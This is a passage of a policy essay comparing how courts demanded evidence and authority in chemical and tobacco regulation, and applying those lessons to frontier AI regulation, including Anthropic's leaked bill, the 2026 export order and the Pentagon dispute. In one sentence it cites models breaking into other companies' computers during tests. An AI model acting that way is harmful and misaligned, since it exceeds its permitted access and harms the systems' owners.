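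The manufacturers sued, arguing that no scientist could say whether such low levels were dangerous. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting with a federal appeals court in New York, wrote the ruling in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (Clark, 1975). He agreed that the science was unsettled but upheld the limit. He reasoned that Congress had told OSHA to protect workers, and that this duty applied "even in circumstances where existing methodology or research is deficient". OSHA could therefore extrapolate from mice to people. It could also require technology that did not yet exist, as the court in the Chrysler airbag case had held about cars.

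The companies also argued that they could not meet the limit. Hooker Chemical's representative said its engineers firmly believed they could not keep its plants running under the proposed rule, according to *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a collection of such predictions compiled by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group. OSHA's own consultant thought the limit might be unachievable and expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise from about 7 cents to nearly 13 cents.

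The main producers complied within 18 months. The consultant had estimated a total cost of about $1 billion, but companies spent $228 million to $278 million, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Within a year of the rule, a company had brought to market a new process that stripped leftover gas out of the plastic and also improved production. The lawsuit delayed the limit by about three months.

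Industry forecasts are not always four times too high. Compliance was cheap where companies found a better way to make the product. The same study found that textile mills spent about a third of what OSHA had predicted on controlling cotton dust. But OSHA's forecast for lead smelters that recycle scrap was much too optimistic because the new smelting technology it expected never caught on. In 1994, most of those plants still exceeded even the old limit for lead in the air.

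### Leaded petrol: acting before the harm

Oil companies had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered them to cut the lead in yearly steps. The Clean Air Act let EPA regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. The additive makers, led by the Ethyl Corporation, argued that this meant EPA had to prove actual harm.

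EPA would have struggled to do that. Americans also took in lead from food, water and paint, so no doctor could point to a patient poisoned by petrol alone. EPA argued that petrol added to a total lead exposure that was already too high for many city children.

A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule. The full court threw out the panel's decision in March 1975, as ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) records, and upheld the rule by five votes to four a year later. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright read "endanger" to refer to a risk of harm, so EPA could act to prevent harm. The agency could rely on a body of suggestive studies when no single study settled the question. Wright also held that the more severe the potential harm, the less probable it has to be for a regulator to act, so "a lesser risk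 of a greater harm" could justify a rule.

In 1977 Congress adopted Wright's reading by rewriting the clause to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, while the amount of lead in petrol fell at roughly the same pace.

Courts still follow the ruling. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's decision to list two "forever chemicals", PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous under the law on cleaning up polluted sites. Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, noted that the unanimous judges relied on the lead case and included Neomi Rao, one of the appeals judges most sceptical of regulation. The clean-up law covers substances that "may present substantial danger", so EPA again had a statute whose wording allowed for doubt.

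### Benzene: the Supreme Court asks for a number

Benzene is a component of petrol and a raw material for many chemicals. By the mid-1970s researchers had shown that it causes leukaemia in people who breathe a lot of it. OSHA presumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe, and its policy was to set the limit as low as companies could manage. In February 1978 it cut the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm.

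The oil industry's trade association won in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and OSHA and the unions took the case to the Supreme Court. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) called the evidence of harm at 10 ppm "sketchy at best". Much of OSHA's explanation concerned exposures well above that level. OSHA had asked the public whether a 1 ppm limit was feasible but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. OSHA itself estimated that the rule would require $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for only 35,000 workers.

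Justice John Paul Stevens found a requirement in the 1970 act that OSHA had overlooked. A standard had to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and a workplace was not unsafe merely because some risk remained. OSHA therefore had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left workers with a significant risk. Stevens considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour.

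Only three other justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule because he thought Congress had given OSHA too much power without guidance. But later courts and OSHA adopted the significant-risk test, and a risk of one in a thousand became the working threshold, although Stevens had warned against treating the test as a mathematical straitjacket.

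In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, accused the majority of ignoring the plain meaning of the act. He also objected on practical grounds that scientists could not yet quantify the risk at 10 ppm, so requiring a number made workers bear the burden of the uncertainty. Stevens partly answered this objection by saying that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could lean towards overprotection in reading the data, provided that reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

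### Working out the benzene risk

To meet the test, OSHA needed a dose-response curve, which relates exposure to extra deaths. Rinsky and colleagues produced the best data in *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), using old air samples to estimate how much benzene each worker in a group had breathed. They measured exposure in ppm-years, the concentration multiplied by the years spent breathing it. Workers with fewer than 40 ppm-years died of leukaemia at about the normal rate, while those with 400 or more died of it at about 66 times that rate.

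A working life in OSHA's calculations is 45 years. A worker at the old limit would accumulate 10 × 45 = 450 ppm-years, and a worker at the new one would accumulate 45. OSHA assumed that the extra risk rises roughly in proportion to the dose, and published these estimates in the preamble to its 1987 rule:

| | At 10 ppm | At 1 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure over 45 years | 450 ppm-years | 45 ppm-years |
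| Extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers | 95 | 10 |
| Compared with one in a thousand | 95 times | 10 times |

Cutting the limit would spare about 85 of every 1,000 workers who would otherwise spend their careers at 10 ppm, so the risk at the old limit was clearly significant.

The estimates depend on the shape of the curve relating exposure to risk. Rinsky and colleagues fitted a steeper one, on which 40 years at 1 ppm multiplies the odds of dying of leukaemia by about 1.7. Around 7 in 1,000 Americans die of leukaemia, so this implies roughly 5 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, half OSHA's figure. On either estimate, the risk left at 1 ppm is well above one in a thousand. *More Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2016 column in the industrial-safety magazine *The Synergist*, puts the one-in-a-thousand level at 0.15 ppm. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it judged that companies could not feasibly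 go lower.

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) set the same 1 ppm limit that the agency had tried to impose in 1978. It took effect on 10 December 1987.

In *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* (1989), Nicholson and Landrigan estimated how many deaths the delay would cause. They counted about 9,600 workers exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm of benzene and 370 exposed to more. From three studies of benzene workers, they estimated that exposure to 10 ppm over a working life would cause 44 to 152 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, a range that includes OSHA's estimate of 95. They concluded that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

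A rough check gives a figure near the bottom of that range. If the 9,600 workers averaged 3 ppm for ten years, each had 30 ppm-years of exposure. OSHA's curve implies about 0.21 extra deaths per 1,000 workers for each ppm-year, so that exposure would cause about 6 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, or about 60 in total.

The Supreme Court caused only part of the delay. OSHA took more than seven years after the ruling to issue a new rule, and for most of that time its new leaders had little enthusiasm for one. Still, OSHA learned to do the calculation. OSHA (2006) justified a lower limit for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, partly by estimating that five years at the old limit would give 11 to 55 of every 1,000 workers the disease. It used the ruling's language of significant risk throughout. The test had become routine, but only for substances with enough sick workers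 or animals to plot how risk rises with dose.

### Asbestos: the price of each life

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral used in insulation, brakes and pipes, had the strongest evidence of harm of any substance in these cases. After ten years of work, EPA issued a rule in 1989 under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 that banned almost all asbestos products in stages. The Fifth Circuit cancelled most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), leaving mainly the ban on new uses.

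Nobody in the case seriously disputed that asbestos kills. But the 1976 act required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The judges held that EPA had to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and show that it would not be enough before considering the next. EPA had mostly compared a total ban with doing nothing.

The judges also divided the cost of each ban by the number of lives that EPA expected it to save over 13 years:

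| Product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Roof coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |

The judges remarked that over 13 years, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and coatings would save.

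EPA expected the complete ban to save 202 lives for $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $4 million per life. Most of the benefit came from a few products, such as brakes. The judges examined the ban product by product, which showed that some parts were very poor value. A cautious agency could have dropped those parts and kept the rest.

The 13-year limit hurt EPA's case more. Asbestos diseases commonly take 20 to 40 years to develop, so the count left out many of the deaths that a ban would prevent. EPA treated those deaths as an extra benefit that it could not quantify. The judges allowed such benefits to decide a close case, but not to outweigh a large gap between the costs and the lives counted as saved.

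EPA did not restrict another existing chemical under that section of the act until 2019. The ruling probably explains much of the delay, since EPA had lost with the best evidence it was ever likely to have. But the programme was already slow. In the 15 years before the ruling, the agency had acted against only five substances, one of them because Congress had ordered it to.

### The 2016 law and its first tests

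In 2016, Congress amended the 1976 act to remove the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical enough to eliminate that risk. EPA still considers cost when choosing among restrictions, and it must still support its rules with substantial evidence, meaning enough that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion.

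No court reviewed a rule made under the new process in the law's first nine and a half years, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*. The first review came after ten years, on 15 September 2026, when the Fifth Circuit cancelled EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride. The chemical is a paint stripper and industrial solvent that can kill people who use it in closed rooms. The rule had banned 40 of its 53 uses and set strict exposure limits for the others.

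*Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the judges found two main faults. EPA had judged the risk of the chemical as a whole, when it should have shown an unreasonable risk for each use. It had also assumed that workers wear no protective equipment, which the judges thought the evidence contradicted. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) adds that the judges held EPA to a stricter standard than the one for ordinary agency rules.

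Congress had removed the words that defeated the asbestos ban, but the same court found a similar requirement in the words that remained. The officials defending the rule also did not fully support it, like Colorado's officials with their AI act. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) reported that by the hearing in June 2025, EPA, then under the Trump administration, had stopped defending some of the policies behind the rule.

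The new asbestos rule has survived so far, for a reason unrelated to its evidence. In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American companies still imported, with phase-outs of up to several years. Chemical trade associations thought the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups thought it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all their challenges because none had proved standing, the legal requirement that a challenger show a concrete injury.

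The associations had given the point about one sentence in their opening brief. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, complained that this left the judges to guess who the members were and how the ban hurt them. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that Olin, a chemical maker the ban directly regulated, had dropped its challenge in May. If Olin had stayed, the judges would probably have had to decide whether EPA's evidence was good enough, and their methylene chloride ruling suggests the ban would have been at risk. The challengers can still seek a rehearing or ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

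Demands for evidence can also help people who want more regulation. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, sent back EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some exposures unregulated, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. The choice of court seems to matter too. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the benzene limit, the 1989 asbestos ban and the methylene chloride rule, and industry often has some say in where a case is heard.

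### Catastrophic AI risk without a dose-response curve

These rules of proof hardly affect the state AI statutes, because legislatures do not have to compile a record. They would matter much more if Congress created an AI regulator, or if a state told an agency to set technical limits on frontier models.

That regulator could cite incidents, such as models breaking into other companies' computers during tests. It could also cite evaluations, in which testers measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluation is a bit like the mouse study in the vinyl chloride case, because both show an effect in an artificial setting, and someone has to judge what it means outside that setting. But Clark's court accepted the mouse study after 13 workers had died of the same disease. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe that would confirm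 an evaluation in this way.

AI risk has no equivalent of the ppm-year either. The state frontier laws set their threshold in computational operations, but nobody has a curve linking operations to deaths.

Suppose a regulator believes that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million Americans. The expected toll is 100 deaths, more than the benzene delay probably caused on the rough estimate above. But the risk to any one American is about 3 in 10 million, thousands of times below the one in a thousand that OSHA uses. The danger would count as trivial under a test built around individual workers. Under Wright's reasoning in the lead case, the regulator would have a decent argument, because the release carries a small risk of very great harm.

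The asbestos court's arithmetic would give no stable answer, because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If blocking the model cost $1 billion, the cost per expected life saved would be $1 million if the chance of the attack were 1 in 1,000, $10 million if it were 1 in 10,000, and $100 million if it were 1 in 100,000.

The strongest argument for demanding evidence first comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, who argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate car crashes from past crashes, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes and no tested theory for calculating their odds. Forecasters' guesses vary enormously. A government that imposes heavy costs because of such a guess cannot properly justify them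 to the people who pay.

Early warnings are also sometimes wrong. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required warning labels instead. Scientists later found that the cancer arose through a process in rats that does not occur in people, and the label requirement ended in 2000.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell answered this view in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is essential, but argue that setting a high bar for it gives some risks more attention than others. Researchers can more easily document harms that have happened before and are simple to measure. Companies control much of the information and choose what to publish. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to postpone rules. The paper concludes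 that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, and lists 15 goals for such rules, including incident reporting and access for outside researchers.

The vinyl chloride record supports the argument that companies control the evidence. By January 1973 American manufacturers knew that European experiments had found liver and kidney tumours in rats at 250 ppm, half the legal limit. According to Clark, they kept this confidential and did not tell the government's research institute until July. The benzene record supports the argument too, since the estimates that finally satisfied the courts depended on air samples from inside factories.

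The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor object to burdensome restrictions based on speculative probabilities, but have long pressed AI companies to be more open. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that force companies to open up. California's SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure, fits both positions reasonably well. The two sides still disagree about blocking a model before anyone has been hurt. On that question, the chemical cases favour the sceptics whenever a statute requires proof of a specific risk.

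The methylene chloride ruling could cause an AI regulator particular trouble. To find the worst case, testers often measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and a company could compare this with EPA's assumption that workers wear no protection. A general-purpose model also has far more than 53 uses, and a regulator that had to prove an unreasonable risk for each one might never finish.

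### Two proposals for blocking a model

Both leading proposals in late 2026 came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

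That bar would be higher than the one in any of the four chemical cases. OSHA and EPA made their own decisions, and judges then reviewed whether the evidence was good enough. Under the leaked bill, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could act. The two sides would also argue over whether "imminent" describes the risk or the catastrophe. The planned release of a dangerous model might be enough to show an imminent risk, but to show an imminent catastrophe the government would need evidence that disaster was close, which it could rarely produce in time.

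Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different approach the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and give the government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

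Amodei's outline would deal with the problem of proof in two ways. Evaluators inside a company would see the kind of evidence OSHA had to wait years for in the vinyl chloride and benzene cases, and the waiting period would apply automatically, without the government having to prove anything. The power to block training is less certain, because a company could still sue over it and the result would depend on what Congress required the government to show. The government would have a good chance under a standard like "may present substantial danger", but might not if it had to show "unreasonable risk" with substantial evidence.

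Past attempts to prove an imminent danger are discouraging. Since 1976 EPA has had the power to ask a judge to act against an "imminently hazardous" chemical, but it has hardly ever done so. In February 2023 the Justice Department used a similar clause of the Clean Air Act to ask a court to order Denka, a synthetic rubber maker in Louisiana, to cut its emissions of chloroprene, a likely carcinogen. The government had air measurements from the neighbourhood and an estimate of how cancer risk rises with exposure. Two years later the case had not gone to trial, and a new administration dropped it.

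If Congress adopts the leaked bill's approach, the government could block a frontier model only after proving to a judge that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under such a law, there is about a 90% chance that no judge will block a model over its developer's objection in the first three years. A single contested order would count against this forecast, but a voluntary withdrawal would not. The forecast would remain untested if Congress instead lets an agency block models first and leaves developers to sue.

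## Authority: whether the regulator had the power to act at all

In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) tobacco rule because Congress had never given the agency power over tobacco. Nobody in the case disputed that cigarettes kill. The FDA had documented the deaths at length, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote the Court's opinion, accepted that tobacco was perhaps the greatest single threat to public health in the country. An agency that loses over authority has to wait for Congress to act, which took nine years in the FDA's case, whereas one that loses over evidence, as OSHA did with benzene, can collect more.

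### Cigarettes as medical devices

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 defines drugs to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades federal officials told Congress that this did not cover cigarettes unless the seller claimed some medical benefit. They changed their minds in the 1990s, when they obtained evidence that manufacturers knew how nicotine affects the brain and designed cigarettes to deliver it. In August 1995 the FDA proposed a rule to regulate cigarettes, and it issued the final version a year later.

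The rule treated nicotine as a drug and the cigarette as a device for delivering it, and its restrictions focused on young people. Shops could not sell cigarettes to anyone under 18 and had to check the photo identification of buyers under 27. Vending machines were allowed only in places closed to minors. Most print advertisements had to use plain black text on white, and companies could not give away branded T-shirts or put up billboards within 1,000 feet of a school or playground.

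Tobacco companies sued the FDA in North Carolina. In 1997 the trial judge upheld the agency's power to regulate tobacco but rejected its advertising limits, and let only the ban on sales to minors take effect during the case. An appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1998, and the Supreme Court agreed 5–4 in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (opinions on FindLaw).

O'Connor's main argument relied on the FDA's own evidence. Under the 1938 act, the FDA may not leave a drug or device on the market unless its benefits to the user outweigh its dangers. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if cigarettes were devices, it would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six laws on smoking since 1965, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The FDA replied that a ban would be more dangerous than leaving cigarettes on sale, because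 smokers would suffer withdrawal and turn to a black market. O'Connor answered that the act requires the product itself to be safe, even if banning it would be more dangerous.

She also thought it mattered that Congress had written those six laws while officials were telling it that the FDA had no power over tobacco. She doubted that Congress would have handed an agency a decision of such economic and political weight "in so cryptic a fashion".

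Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the words of the act plainly covered nicotine. In his view, the act did not require a ban, and even if it did, that would limit the agency's choice of remedies, not its jurisdiction. He read the later laws as leaving the question of jurisdiction open, since Congress had also rejected bills that would have taken the power away. He added that voters who disliked the rule could hold the president who had backed it accountable.

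The main question is whether the act required the FDA to ban tobacco products. If Breyer was right that it did not, O'Connor's best argument fails, and what remains is mostly an inference from laws that Congress passed decades later. Breyer's reading of the text is more natural, but it would also have let the FDA claim power over a product that about a quarter of American adults used, based on a 1938 definition that officials had said for decades did not cover it. A claim limited to minors might have done better, though nicotine affects adults in the same way and the FDA's theory had no obvious limit.

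### A better statute, 13 years later

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*. President Obama signed it in June, almost 13 years after the FDA's rule. The lawsuit took the first three and a half of those years, and Congress took the rest. The Senate passed a bill in 2004 and the House passed one in 2008, but neither became law. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported the legislation, while smaller rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead.

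| | 1996 rule | 2009 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of a cigarette | Device that delivers a drug | A category of its own, "tobacco product" |
| Test the FDA applies | Safe and effective | Appropriate for the protection of public health |
| Sales to minors, vending machines, branded gifts | Restricted | FDA had to reissue these limits nearly unchanged |
| Billboards near schools | Banned | FDA had to reconsider the ban in light of free-speech rulings |
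| Contents of cigarettes | No limits | Most flavours banned; FDA may cut nicotine, but not to zero |
| New products | No review | FDA must approve them before sale |
| Ban on all cigarettes | Required, on O'Connor's reading | Forbidden |

The statute was stronger than the rule in most respects and removed the contradiction that had defeated the rule. Congress also required graphic warnings on packs, which companies then challenged as forced speech.

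The harm from the 13-year delay is hard to estimate. About 36% of high school students smoked in 1997 and about 20% in 2009, so youth smoking fell by almost half without the rule, partly because cigarette makers gave up billboards and branded merchandise in 1998 to settle lawsuits by the states. But the FDA had estimated that one in three young people who become regular smokers will die early from smoking. If the rule would have sped up the decline even slightly, the delay caused many thousands of early deaths.

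### How the argument hardened

For O'Connor, the point about cryptic delegation was a supporting reason, but by 2022 it could decide a case. That January, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court blocked an emergency rule requiring large employers to make their staff, about 84 million workers in all, either get vaccinated against Covid-19 or wear masks and take weekly tests. The majority reasoned that Congress had put OSHA in charge of workplace dangers, whereas people could catch Covid anywhere, and that OSHA had never issued a rule like this in its 50 years. OSHA withdrew the rule within two weeks.

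*West Virginia v. EPA*, decided in June 2022, was the first case in which a Supreme Court majority opinion used the name "major questions doctrine". It concerned a 2015 climate plan. The Clean Air Act let EPA base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and EPA had decided that this included moving production from coal to gas and renewables. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency making a decision of that size needs "clear congressional authorization". Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent, much as Breyer had, that Congress uses broad words because it cannot foresee every problem. The plan had never taken effect, but the power industry met the plan's 2030 target by 2019.

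Agencies lost another advantage in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring fishermen challenged a rule making them pay for government observers on their boats. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 ruling, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. The FDA lost in 2000 even though *Chevron* still applied, so an agency that tried the same thing today would start from a worse position.

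The major questions doctrine had mostly hurt Democratic presidents until February 2026, when six U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down many of President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains that the dispute was over whether a power to "regulate … importation" in an emergency includes a power to tax imports.

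Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs*, 2026). That would matter a great deal for AI, because the federal government has mostly justified its interventions by national security. But *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) reported that only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, thinks the doctrine does not belong in foreign affairs. So a company that invoked the doctrine against a national-security order could not count on five votes, though it might still win on the wording of the statute.

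### Borrowed powers over AI

No statute gives a federal agency general power over AI models, so officials who want to act have to rely on a power that Congress granted for something else.

| Statute | What it allows | Use on AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requiring a licence before technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Does not cover use by Americans |
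| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting government orders first; collecting information from industry | Reporting duty for large training runs, 2023 to 2025; threat to Anthropic, February 2026 | Concerns national defence, not product safety |
| Procurement-security laws (2011 and 2018) | Excluding risky suppliers from government systems | Orders against Anthropic, March 2026 | Government purchases only |
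| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Stopping unfair or deceptive practices | Cases over false claims about AI products | Works case by case, usually after the harm |

Trump's executive order of June 2026 avoids the problem by setting up a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the administration could not have gone further without a statute, and courts would immediately stop a permit scheme that lacked one.

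Events in June tested that prediction. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company by letter to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they now needed a way to check their users' nationality.

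Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned the next day. The government had therefore held back a product until Anthropic changed it, which is roughly what a licensing agency does.

In the meantime, OpenAI had agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that OpenAI said it did not want this to become the normal process, but that going along was the best way to reach a wider release.

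Commentators who disagree about most things have described the result in similar words. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), and the progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe it as de facto licensing. The Center's report says officials finalised the framework in early August and did not publish it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

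An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Without them, a company has trouble starting a lawsuit, because it cannot show that an official broke an unpublished rule.

### Why neither company sued in June

Just Security's prediction assumed that somebody would go to court. No lawsuit over either episode has surfaced.

OpenAI had little to sue over because it had agreed to a request rather than received an order that a court could set aside. It could perhaps have argued that officials coerced it, but it would have had to prove the coercion while waiting for the same officials to approve its release.

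Anthropic had an order to challenge and a decent argument against it. In advisory opinions since 2009, Commerce had generally said that a foreign customer's use of software on an American server was not an export. But the 2018 export law exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge agencies. The exemption rules out arbitrary-and-capricious review and leaves claims that are harder to win, such as that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

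A lawsuit would also have been too slow. Anthropic's fastest win of the year, in its case against the Pentagon, took 17 days from complaint to injunction. The export order lasted 18 days, and once Lutnick withdrew it, a judge would probably have dismissed the case as moot.

The company's own views may have played a part. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* condemns the June order as arbitrary but points out that Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It would have been awkward for Anthropic to sue to establish that the government has no such power.

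### The Pentagon case

Three months earlier, Anthropic had sued the same administration twice on the same day. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei refused publicly. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

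The Pentagon followed up with formal designations under two procurement statutes, one from 2011 and one from 2018. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that the statutes grant separate powers, each with its own route to court. On 9 March the company sued in San Francisco over the first designation and in the D.C. Circuit over the second.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She wrote in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government had conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors. The 2011 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The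 Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, because the risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract instead of the intelligence office. The day after the designation, that official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. Anthropic lost its broadest claim about authority, that the president's directive exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had argued it only in passing.

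A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The wording of the statutes probably explains part of the split, since the 2018 law concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

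On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The best opposing argument is about reliance. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

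The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won under one statute and lost under the other. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling as well.

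Anthropic had several reasons to fight this order that it did not have with the June one. The order had no end date, and Anthropic told the court that it could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Congress had provided a way to challenge it in court. Trump and Hegseth had also announced their motives on social media, which gave Anthropic evidence it would probably have lacked against Commerce.

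### Should officials use old statutes?

The tobacco case gives the best argument for using existing, broadly worded laws. Congress took nine years to replace the FDA tobacco rule that the Supreme Court struck down, and AI models improve within months. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Legislators choose broad words so that officials can deal with dangers nobody has foreseen, and, as Breyer argued, voters know whom to blame for what those officials do.

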